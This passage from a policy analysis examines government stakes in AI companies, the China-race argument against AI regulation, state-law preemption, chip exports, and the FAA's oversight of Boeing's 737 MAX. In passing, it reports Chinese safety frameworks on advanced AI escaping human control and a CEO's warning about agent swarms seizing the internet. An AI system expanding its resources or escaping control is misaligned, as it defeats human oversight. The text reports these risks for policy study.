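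Critics worry most about the conflict of interest. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares the government to a referee who now has a personal stake in the teams. Similar conflicts can arise without shares. Nvidia agreed to pay the government 25 percent of its sales of one advanced chip to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lawsuit alleges Trump strong-armed Intel*, so the government earns more when it allows more exports. Some Democrats in Congress fear that stakes will influence permits and other regulatory decisions. Nobody has yet shown that the Intel stake changed a particular rule, though the board papers suggest why a company might expect such an effect.

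Favouritism could also harm companies that the government holds no shares in. The Los Angeles Times column *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026) argues that backing some companies puts more promising competitors at a disadvantage. A small AI developer might lose a federal contract to a company whose success would raise the value of the public's shares. Companies can also do favours for the government. Scott Lincicome, also of the Cato Institute, called the Intel deal "straight-up coercion" and said that companies under such pressure start basing decisions on politics, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Team's Secret Ultimatum Exposed in Court*.

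The managers of a public fund would also have a duty to protect its value. They might lobby against a costly safety rule as any large shareholder would, but from inside the government. If a developer were failing, they would want to save the public's investment. Protecting that investment would be a poor reason for a rescue, because a government that owns 5 percent of a company recovers only five cents of every dollar of shareholder value it saves. But officials who had praised the investment would find its loss embarrassing, so a promise not to rescue the company would be harder to believe.

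How serious these problems are depends on the kind of stake, because profit and control do not have to go together.

| Arrangement | Does the public gain if the shares rise? | What can officials control? |
|---|---|---|
| Passive shares, as at Intel | Yes | Little, apart from exceptional votes and the warrant |
| Public wealth fund, as OpenAI and Lutnick suggest | Yes | Depends on the fund's rules |
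| Investment accounts, as Bessent suggests | Yes, through the accounts | Depends on who votes the shares |
| Veto share, as at U.S. Steel | Not necessarily | The decisions that the veto covers |
| No shares, as at Nvidia | Only through taxes and private savings | Nothing formally, though pressure may work |

A veto share in a developer could let the government block a dangerous release without giving it a financial interest in sales. It would also give officials another way to punish a company they disliked. And they could still decline to use the veto if they feared the stock market would fall.

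## The race with China as a reason to hold back regulation

President Trump refused in September 2026 to support a slowdown in AI development, telling reporters that "Whoever wins AI, wins", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. Unlike the fear of a financial collapse, this argument applies to healthy companies too, and it is a reason for lenient regulation rather than financial support.

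The argument for holding back regulation because of the race with China assumes that leading in AI gives a country a decisive advantage in national power, that regulation slows the leader down, that the rival keeps going at full speed, and that losing the lead would do more harm than the regulation would prevent. If any of these assumptions is false for a particular rule, the race is a poor reason to drop that rule.

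### Testing the premises

The best evidence for the first premise is military. In NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026), Gregory Allen, who helped develop AI weapons at the Defense Department, says that both governments regard advanced AI chips as "foundational to the future of military superiority". US forces' continued use of Claude during the war with Iran also supports the premise. But a country gains power from AI only when its soldiers and businesses use it. Security vetting alone took 18 months for Anthropic, so a six-month lead in the laboratory could disappear before a new supplier's model reached any soldiers.

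Good estimates of what rules cost a developer are scarce. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, calculated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which the group expects because it assumes companies would adopt AI faster. The figure does not measure compliance costs. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for its AI Act estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, or about 4 percent, plus the cost of verification. But that estimate was for ordinary products such as software for screening job applicants.

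A frontier developer would pay more for compliance than a start-up would, but probably a smaller share of its budget. Suppose a company that spends $10 billion a year hires 100 compliance staff at $500,000 each and pays outside auditors $20 million. That comes to $70 million, or 0.7 percent of its spending. A start-up might struggle to pay even five such people, so the industry's complaints about cost are more convincing for small companies than for the largest developers.

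Delay could matter more than money. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China and a new rule makes US developers wait 30 days before each release. They can keep training the next model while they wait, so the lead in released models falls to about five months and stays there. A rule that slowed development itself by 10 percent would do more damage, because US companies would make 10.8 months of progress each year while their Chinese rivals made 12, and the six-month lead would be gone in five years. The second premise is therefore a much stronger argument against limits on the pace of development than against testing or disclosure rules.

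China regulates AI, in some respects more strictly than the United States. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering many generative AI services to the public. A 2024 technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and a refusal rate of at least 95 percent on requests that a model should refuse. Much of this testing concerns political content, and the rules exempt research that never reaches the public. DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, still startled the US industry in January 2025 with a cheap and capable chatbot.

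Since 2024, Chinese safety frameworks have also covered the possibility that an advanced system might try to expand its own resources and escape human control, according to a Reuters investigation cited in *ترامب يرفض فرملة الذكاء الاصطناعي.. والصين في قلب السباق*, a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. In September 2026, President Xi Jinping proposed a global pact on AI governance. None of this shows that China would slow the development of its best models, and a US government that did so alone would be gambling. But Chinese officials could say the same about Washington, since Trump has said publicly that he will not slow down.

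The fourth premise requires comparing probabilities as well as stakes. Suppose that losing the lead would cost the United States $10 trillion, and that a testing rule raises the chance of losing it by half a percentage point. The expected cost of the rule is $50 billion. If the rule also cuts the chance of a $1 trillion cyber disaster by 6 percentage points, its expected benefit is $60 billion and it is worth having. If it cuts that chance by only 4 points, the expected benefit falls to $40 billion, which is less than the cost. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the example shows that a rule that barely changes who wins can be worth having even when the stakes are enormous.

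### From Biden's order to the Action Plan

Officials who cite China may have other reasons for their decisions. One test is whether they would have made the same decisions if China had no AI industry.

Trump probably would have repealed President Biden's 2023 order on AI even without a race with China. The order used the Defense Production Act to make developers share safety-test results with the government before releasing very capable models. Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025, a week before the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, alarmed investors. The Republican platform had promised the repeal six months earlier, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas".

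Vice President JD Vance explained the new approach at an AI summit in Paris that February. He said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", The Washington Times (2025) reported. The United States did not sign a joint statement that more than 60 nations signed, according to the Associated Press (2025). China also signed it. Vance mainly criticized European regulation, so the race with China explains only part of his position.

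OpenAI adapted the argument to its own business in March 2025. In the White House submission that requested tax credits and loans, it also proposed relief from state AI laws for developers who cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. It wanted the government to protect its ability to train models on copyrighted work without permission. It warned that if Chinese developers had unrestricted access to data and American companies did not, "the race for AI is effectively over." The premise is plausible, since more data can make a better model. But newspapers and authors had been suing OpenAI over copyright since 2023, so the company would have wanted this protection even without Chinese competition.

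The White House's AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, followed in July 2025. It left copyright law unchanged but directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, to reconsider orders and investigations that "unduly burden AI innovation". DiResta's *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation* describes the clearest example, an order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool. The commission accused Rytr in 2024 of giving customers the means to write fake reviews, and it set the order aside in December 2025. Two Republican commissioners had opposed the case from the start because they thought it legally unsound. National power hardly depends on such a tool, so the race with China looks more like the stated reason for setting the order aside than the actual cause.

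### Overriding state laws

Congress has repeatedly declined to stop the states from regulating AI. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump asked Republicans that November to try again in the annual defence bill, but that attempt also failed. *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (Common Dreams, 2025) reports that his post making the request complained of "DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion) and praised AI investment for boosting the economy.

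Trump then acted on his own, issuing an order on 11 December 2025 titled *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). He wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win it. He also complained that states were forcing ideological bias into models. A president cannot repeal state laws by himself, so the order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states, told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" laws, and made states with such laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. It also asked the FTC to explain when state laws that make models alter truthful answers conflict with the federal ban on deceiving consumers.

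The task force's most prominent target was Colorado, which had passed a law that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in decisions about jobs, housing and loans. Elon Musk's xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. *Justice Department joins Elon Musk's xAI* (Prentzel, 2026) reports that the department's lawyers said the law endangered the country's position as "the global AI leader". But their legal claim did not depend on competition with China. They argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it allowed some discrimination intended to promote diversity. CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law* quotes a senior official's objection to "woke DEI ideology".

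Colorado replaced the law on 14 May, before any court had ruled. The new version relies mainly on notices to consumers and removes what the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, called "many important safety and testing requirements". Federal pressure may have contributed to the change, but Governor Jared Polis had worried about the original law's effect on innovation since he signed it in 2024 (National Law Review, *U.S. AI Law*, 2026). Federal pressure continued after the repeal. In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's, and EPIC replied that the commission has no such power.

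The effort also reached laws with no obvious connection to China. In August the Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on nudification technology, which turns photographs into fake nudes, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Whatever the legal merits of the case, such software seems unlikely to help the United States keep its lead.

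A more serious proposal in Congress, drafted by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. In return, large developers would have faced independent audits every six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). The pair introduced the safety provisions in July as the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. After the Democrats won the midterm elections, Trahan began rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws.

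By late November the main federal attempts to override state laws had produced no statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The courts had not yet ruled on the government's legal theories either. States kept legislating. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law although CCIA asked him to veto it, and Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill that would make developers publish safety protocols and report incidents. The administration has used the race with China to publicly justify attacking state laws, but this argument has not persuaded Congress to override them.

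### The delayed order on model reviews

On 21 May 2026, Trump postponed an executive order on reviewing new AI models, hours before he was due to sign it. He said he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead" over China. Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed banks and officials because it could find weaknesses in software. Gold and Holmes (2026) report in *White House postpones executive order on AI* that one draft gave the government up to 90 days to examine such models before release, while some companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days. Participation would have been voluntary.

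Reuters' *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* relayed a different account from the news site Semafor, which reported that Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House adviser David Sacks had pushed for the delay. Both accounts may be true, since people who lobby a president tend to use arguments he already likes. But the stated reason is weak, because a developer that feared losing ground to China could have declined the review.

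Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that it sets a review period of up to 30 days and gives the government no power to block a launch. The race argument, or the lobbying behind it, therefore delayed the order by 12 days and shortened the review by perhaps two-thirds from the longest period under discussion. The order still went ahead because officials also saw powerful models as a security threat.

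### Chief executives who asked for a slower pace

Several leaders of AI developers asked for a slowdown rather than welcoming Trump's position, which suggests that developers did not simply want to be left alone. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay warning that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He presented this as a danger to prepare for, not a firm forecast.

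Amodei proposed that companies increase their models' capabilities more slowly, without stopping development, so that they had time to test and secure the models. Outside evaluators would come first, then safety standards shared between companies, and later cooperation between governments, including talks with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, and Musk posted that "Dario is right". Satya Nadella of Microsoft also indicated agreement.

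Amodei accepts much of the race argument. He wants to keep advanced chips from China and to stop Chinese companies from stealing or copying US models. He also says a slowdown must never delay US developers by more than the country's lead. With a six-month lead, for example, they could spend up to six months on extra safety work without falling behind. He values a lead partly because it gives a country time for safety work.

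Trump rejected the idea of an AI slowdown within two days. He called it part of a conspiracy that benefits only China, although Chinese state media had attacked it too. Global Times' *Why rivals Altman, Musk and Amodei made a rare joint call* (2026) cites Chinese experts who saw the debate as a "silent AI Cold War" intended to hold their country back. Hsiao's *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (2026) reports that European governments also said halting AI was not an option.

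Trump's refusal removed the prospect of federal support for a coordinated slowdown, though it repealed no rule because the proposal had not become one. China was again only part of the explanation. Trump also called the danger "a hoax" and said robots were not going to take over the world. Someone who believes that would refuse to slow down even without a rival. He did concede a need for "some regulation", according to *Trump ignora llamados a frenar la IA y prioriza la competencia*, an Argentine report from Mejor Informado.

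Sacks doubted the executives' motives. He called the proposal an attempt at "regulatory capture", in which established companies seek rules that hinder newer rivals, and pointed out that the executives' companies could face huge lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He added that a company that thought its models too dangerous could slow down on its own and should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". But a developer that slows down alone may lose customers and investors to its nearest competitors, which are American. The executives therefore had reason to want a joint arrangement even if China posed no threat.

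Their conduct was less consistent than their posts. Musk endorsed a slower pace five months after his company sued Colorado and four months after he reportedly helped delay a voluntary review. OpenAI had asked for relief from state laws in 2025. A company can want all developers to slow down together and still oppose any rule that applies to it alone. Jensen Huang, who dismisses the risks as overblown, has a simpler interest because his company, Nvidia, sells chips to nearly all the developers. The AI industry therefore has no single view of regulation, and lenient regulation does not always give its leaders what they say they want.

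### Chip sales to China

Chip export policy shows how seriously the government takes its own argument. If leadership in AI determines national power, the United States should be more reluctant to sell advanced chips to China than to let Colorado regulate hiring software.

In 2025 the Trump administration first tightened and then loosened controls on chip exports to China. In April it required a licence to export Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits, but in July it said it would grant one. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 was about 18 months behind Nvidia's best chip, according to AFP's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2025). Three days after the announcement, Trump signed the order against state AI laws on the grounds that the country was in a race with its adversaries.

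Supporters defend the policy on security grounds. Sacks argued that selling American chips abroad spreads American technology, and Huang warned that export limits encourage China to build its own chip industry. If Chinese developers rely on Nvidia, Washington can at least cut them off later. But Beijing reportedly told Chinese companies not to buy the H20, which suggests it intended to avoid such dependence anyway. Allen thinks the chips are valuable to China because China has trouble making equivalents.

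Commercial interests are another possible explanation. Nvidia lobbied for months to sell the H200, and the government was to receive a quarter of the revenue. The White House also helped Nvidia defeat the Gain AI Act, a 2025 bill that would have given American customers first claim on advanced chips. Microsoft and Amazon supported the bill, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill*. The administration therefore sided with the company selling chips to China against US companies that wanted those chips for their own AI.

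By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, which are both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The approvals show what the US government was willing to allow, even though China may have gained little from them.

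Policy tightened again after the scandal over Huang's links to a suspected Chinese agent. In November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese developers' ability to rent powerful chips in overseas data centres. In early December congressional leaders agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that one would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The other two would require makers to track exported chips and would press US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

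Trump has repeatedly supported keeping Blackwell chips from China, although in 2025 he suggested he was open to selling a downgraded version. The security argument therefore limited which chips could be sold, but not firmly. Within that limit, trade diplomacy and Nvidia's sales seem to have mattered at least as much as security. The administration's treatment of Anthropic also fits poorly with its argument, since a government that put the race first is unlikely to risk several billion dollars of a leading developer's revenue over two contract terms.

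### The best case for restraint

The best case for holding back regulation starts from the possibility that AI will soon do much of the work of improving AI. A small lead could then grow quickly, and a country that fell behind might never catch up. Governments can add a rule later, so delaying one is easier to reverse than losing the lead. The leading country also has more influence over how other countries use the technology. If American rules let China take the lead, the most powerful systems might belong to developers who answer to an authoritarian government, which could make the world less safe.

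Supporters of this view also doubt that legislators can write good rules for a technology that changes every few months. States may define AI differently or make conflicting demands. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, gives the example of laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do so. Vance credited an "open regulatory environment" with attracting investment, and said that more than half of the world's estimated $700 billion of AI spending in 2028 would go to the United States.

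Europe's lag in AI is weaker evidence against regulation than it looks. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, nearly two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it cannot explain why American developers were already ahead. Conflicting state laws are a nuisance, but that is a reason to pass one good federal law rather than none. If AI does begin to improve itself quickly, the danger will grow along with the leading country's advantage. A catastrophe may be as hard to reverse as losing the race, so the risk of being unable to correct a mistake later counts for regulation as well as against it.

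Some rules would help the United States stay ahead. A requirement to protect models from theft, for example, makes it harder for China to obtain them without paying for the research. Incident reports let developers learn from each other's failures, with little burden on either side. The race argument gives a government little reason to reject such measures. It is much more persuasive against a unilateral limit on the pace of development, which would shrink the lead every year and could eventually eliminate it without providing the intended safety.

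## Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

Boeing builds fighters and tankers for the Pentagon, and it has been the only US maker of large airliners since it bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997, during the wave of defence mergers. If governments go easy on companies they cannot replace, Boeing is likely to be one of them. Two of its new 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve every airliner design, had left most of the checking to Boeing employees. But after the second crash, the agency grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

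### How Boeing's employees certify Boeing's aircraft

Before a US manufacturer's airliner can carry passengers, the FAA must issue a type certificate confirming that the design meets safety standards. The manufacturer must show that the design complies, and the FAA must check. Because the agency has limited staff, the law lets it delegate some of this checking to qualified people outside government, as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains. The FAA has done so for more than 50 years. Foreign aviation authorities do the same, because a manufacturer's engineers usually know the product best.

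For example, a Boeing engineer might review the test results for a new hydraulic pump and sign a statement that the pump meets the standard. If the engineer is an "authorized representative" of the FAA, that signature counts as the FAA's. But Boeing pays the engineer's salary and decides on promotions. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role when the company was developing the MAX.

The FAA once appointed such engineers individually, and each had a contact at the agency. Between 2005 and 2009, it introduced a programme that gave the authority to Boeing itself. Boeing then chose and managed the representatives, who communicated with the FAA's specialists through Boeing managers. The agency had fewer questions to answer but also heard fewer warnings. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that representatives once knew they would lose their livelihood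 if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

The FAA meant to delegate routine work and keep new or safety-critical features for itself. It delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks in 2013, about a third, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 percent. In a Boeing survey that year, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

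### An old airliner with new software

Boeing developed the MAX under pressure from its European rival Airbus, which was offering airlines the more fuel-efficient A320neo. Boeing put larger engines on the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967, instead of designing a new airliner. A manufacturer can add a new version to an existing certificate without proving the whole design again.

Airlines could also save money if pilots of the previous 737 could switch to the MAX without training in a flight simulator. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required this training. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and could buy 191 more, so the FAA's decision could have cost Boeing between $200 million and almost $400 million.

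The larger engines also made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without any action by the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser, part of the tail. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS would push the nose down, and could do so again after the pilots had corrected it.

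Boeing expected pilots to deal with such a fault, and federal guidance assumes they will respond within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". The following year, Boeing staff discussed describing MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because emphasising that it was new might lead to more certification work and training. An authorized representative agreed with the plan. A Boeing lawyer later told the House committee that the team had decided to keep using the name MCAS.

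In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it could move the stabiliser further at low speeds. Hours after two senior managers approved the change, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

| What Boeing knew | When | What the FAA knew |
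|---|---|---|
| A test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS | 2012 | The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the agency |
| The redesigned MCAS had more power at low speed | March 2016 | Its test pilots knew; its training and Boeing oversight offices learned after the first crash |
| An authorized representative was worried about faulty sensors and repeated activation | June 2016 | The representative raised it inside Boeing but not with the agency |
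| A warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most aircraft | August 2017 | Boeing told the agency after the first crash |

Boeing and the FAA were therefore both partly to blame for the missing information. An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reached a similar view. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reports that the panel found Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators about MCAS. But the panel also thought that the FAA's requirements had not kept up with increasingly complex aircraft. Its own report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), describes information about MCAS as so fragmented among FAA offices that its importance was hard to recognise.

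The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. It blamed weaknesses in that process, including poor guidance on adding new technology to old aircraft models. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. A regulator can therefore fail without deliberately ignoring a violation if its rules let the company keep important results to itself.

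### Two crashes and a late grounding

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times. Nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive to pilots, but it had deleted a reference to MCAS from the draft.

That December, the FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. It still let the aircraft fly while Boeing changed the software, and the next crash came three months later. If the fleet's life were 30 years, the estimate would mean an average of one crash every two years, and fewer at first, when few of the aircraft were in service. A repair within months could therefore have looked quick enough, but an average is a poor guide to when the next crash will happen.

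On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. By 12 March, authorities in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the aircraft. That evening the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, said the agency's review "provides no basis to order grounding". The next day Canada grounded the MAX, and Boeing showed the FAA flight data and wreckage that linked the two crashes. The FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon.

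The United States therefore grounded the MAX a day or two after many other countries. No MAX crashed in that time, so the delay embarrassed the FAA but killed no one. The FAA's decision to leave the aircraft in service after the Lion Air crash did much more harm. But foreign regulators had also left it in service, even those with no reason to protect an American manufacturer. They had relied on the FAA's certification and on what Boeing told airlines, so they repeated the FAA's mistake.

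In March 2019, the foreign authorities thought two similar crashes of a new aircraft were enough reason to ground it until they knew more. The FAA wanted data connecting the crashes before it acted. That standard may prevent needless groundings, but it favours the manufacturer when evidence is slow to arrive, and much of the evidence in this case came from Boeing.

### Twenty months on the ground

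The FAA did not let the MAX fly again until November 2020. It required Boeing to make MCAS compare both sensors, and it mandated the simulator training that Boeing had worked to avoid. Meanwhile, Boeing dismissed its chief executive and stopped making the aircraft for several months. In January 2020 the company estimated that the grounding would cost it more than $18 billion. A government that put protecting Boeing above everything else would not have imposed these requirements or grounded the aircraft for so long.

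Boeing still had influence over the agency during those months, so the harsh sanction did not make the regulator fully independent. The Republican-chaired Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests for returning the MAX to service, which measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The committee also found that FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's review of the crashes.

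Congress tightened the rules in December 2020, including by requiring the FAA to approve the individual employees whom manufacturers choose to act on the agency's behalf. Two months later, the inspector general still found weak oversight of these employees and a shortage of engineering resources, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021).

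The next serious failure began in Boeing's factory. On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day, responding much faster than it had in 2019.

Later that month the FAA also capped Boeing's production of the MAX at 38 a month. Boeing had been planning to reach about 50, so the cap threatened its recovery. At first the cap restrained Boeing less than it seemed to, because quality problems and a strike kept output below 38 for most of the next year. In October 2025 the FAA raised the limit to 42. It had already started letting Boeing again issue some final safety certificates for individual aircraft, a task the agency had taken back after the crashes.

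The FAA could impose the cap without being good at inspecting factories, because limiting production is simpler than finding a missing bolt. The inspector general audited the agency's oversight of 737 and 787 production and found weaknesses that limited its ability to identify and resolve problems, according to the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*.

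### The criminal case

Boeing's legal penalties were much milder than the grounding. Before the MAX entered service, the FAA had investigated production and compliance problems at the company. Boeing settled those cases in December 2015 for $12 million, with up to $24 million more to pay if it failed to meet its commitments. The initial payment was about 0.015 percent of the more than $80 billion in gross profit Boeing had made between 2010 and 2015. In 2021 it paid $5.4 million more for failing to meet those commitments.

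In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, because two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors promised to drop the charge if the company complied with its terms for three years. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, but about 70 percent of this was compensation for airlines and another $500 million was for the victims' families. The criminal fine was $243.6 million, little more than 1 percent of what Boeing expected the grounding to cost. Prosecutors said the misconduct was not pervasive and did not involve senior management. They charged only one person, one of the two pilots, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

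The door plug blew off two days before the agreement's three-year term ended. In May 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper programme to prevent fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, pay a second fine of the same size and accept an independent monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected that deal in December, objecting to the role of diversity policy in choosing the monitor and to the court's small say in the choice.

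The Trump administration abandoned the guilty plea. Under a non-prosecution agreement in May 2025, Boeing promised to pay or invest more than $1.1 billion, including $444.5 million for the families and $455 million for its own safety and compliance programmes. It would hire a compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor. O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025. He wrote that the agreement did not secure the accountability needed to keep the flying public safe, but that he had little power to make prosecutors continue. Some families asked a federal appeals court to revive the case.

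Boeing's importance may help explain this outcome. The government can exclude a company from federal contracts after a criminal conviction, and two months before the agreement President Trump had chosen Boeing to build the F-47, the Air Force's next fighter. But the timing is weak evidence, because the Justice Department often settles with large companies that have no military role. The department also argued that a settlement guaranteed the families benefits that a trial might not, and the pilot's acquittal had made the case harder to win.

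### A loan fund that Boeing did not use

Boeing might have needed a financial rescue as well. In early 2020 the MAX was still grounded when the pandemic stopped most air travel. In March the company asked for at least $60 billion in public and private support for the aerospace industry, including loan guarantees. Congress then set aside $17 billion for loans to "businesses critical to maintaining national security". Many in Washington believed the fund was meant largely for Boeing.

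The Treasury could demand shares or similar rights in return for the loans, and Boeing's chief executive, David Calhoun, said the company would look at other options if the government insisted. On 30 April Boeing sold $25 billion of bonds to private investors, who had offered to buy far more, and said it no longer planned to seek government aid. Almost all the money the Treasury lent from the fund went instead to YRC Worldwide, a trucking company that carried freight for the military, and the Treasury took about 30 percent of its shares.

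Boeing still benefited from government action. The Federal Reserve's bond-buying programme, announced in March, had calmed the market in which Boeing borrowed. The Air Force also released $882 million that it had been withholding because of defects in Boeing's tanker aircraft. That resembled a covert bailout, since the government helped Boeing through a cash shortage by giving up a means of making it fix the tankers.

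Investors did not treat Boeing's debt as government-backed. The company paid about 4.5 percentage points more than the Treasury on its ten-year bonds. At that spread, borrowing the full $25 billion would cost Boeing about $1.1 billion a year more than it would cost the government. The spread might have been wider without the loan fund, so some investors may have counted on partial help.

### Why the FAA deferred to Boeing

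The FAA may have deferred to Boeing to protect a national champion. The House committee called the FAA's conduct "regulatory capture" and found several cases where managers overruled their own experts, including on lightning protection for the 787 Dreamliner and a rudder cable on the MAX. The FAA also excused Boeing from fitting a modern crew-alerting system to the MAX, accepting that this would be impractical and expensive. In an FAA staff survey, 56 percent of respondents in the certification service thought external pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of staff in the wider safety organisation responded, so the survey may overstate the problem.

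This evidence shows that managers gave weight to Boeing's commercial interests, but not that they did so for the sake of the nation. In 1996, Congress had removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation. Ordinary closeness between an agency and the industry it oversees could have produced the same decisions. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety at the time of the crashes, had left the agency to work for the aerospace industry's trade association and then returned. In 2012, he and a Boeing employee co-chaired the committee that advised the FAA on how to improve certification. Democratic staff wrote the House report, though a Republican-led Senate inquiry found similar deference.

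A better test is whether the FAA treated Boeing differently from less important companies. Boeing at first approved about 40 percent of the MAX's certification plans itself, and later approved more. The international panel thought it unusual for the FAA to let a manufacturer do this, but the panel had not studied other manufacturers closely. In 2018 four US aircraft makers approved about 94 percent of the certification work on their own aircraft, so heavy delegation was not special treatment for Boeing.

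A lack of staff explains more of what the FAA missed. Its Boeing office had about 45 employees, including 24 engineers, or one engineer for every 62 authorized representatives. Only six of the engineers were senior. Each Boeing programme had two technical staff, some of them new. According to Insurance Journal (2019), the international panel found that too few FAA specialists worked on the MAX and that they had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS. One representative at Boeing wrote in 2016 that there was "no confidence that the FAA is understanding what they are accepting".

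But a shortage of experts does not explain why FAA managers ignored the experts they had, and more staff would not have helped if managers had continued to side with Boeing. While the FAA was certifying the 787, one of its engineers proposed enclosing the plane's lithium batteries in a steel container. A former colleague testified that managers did not support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's representatives, who approved the batteries without the container. After two battery incidents in January 2013, the FAA grounded the 787 and then required a steel container.

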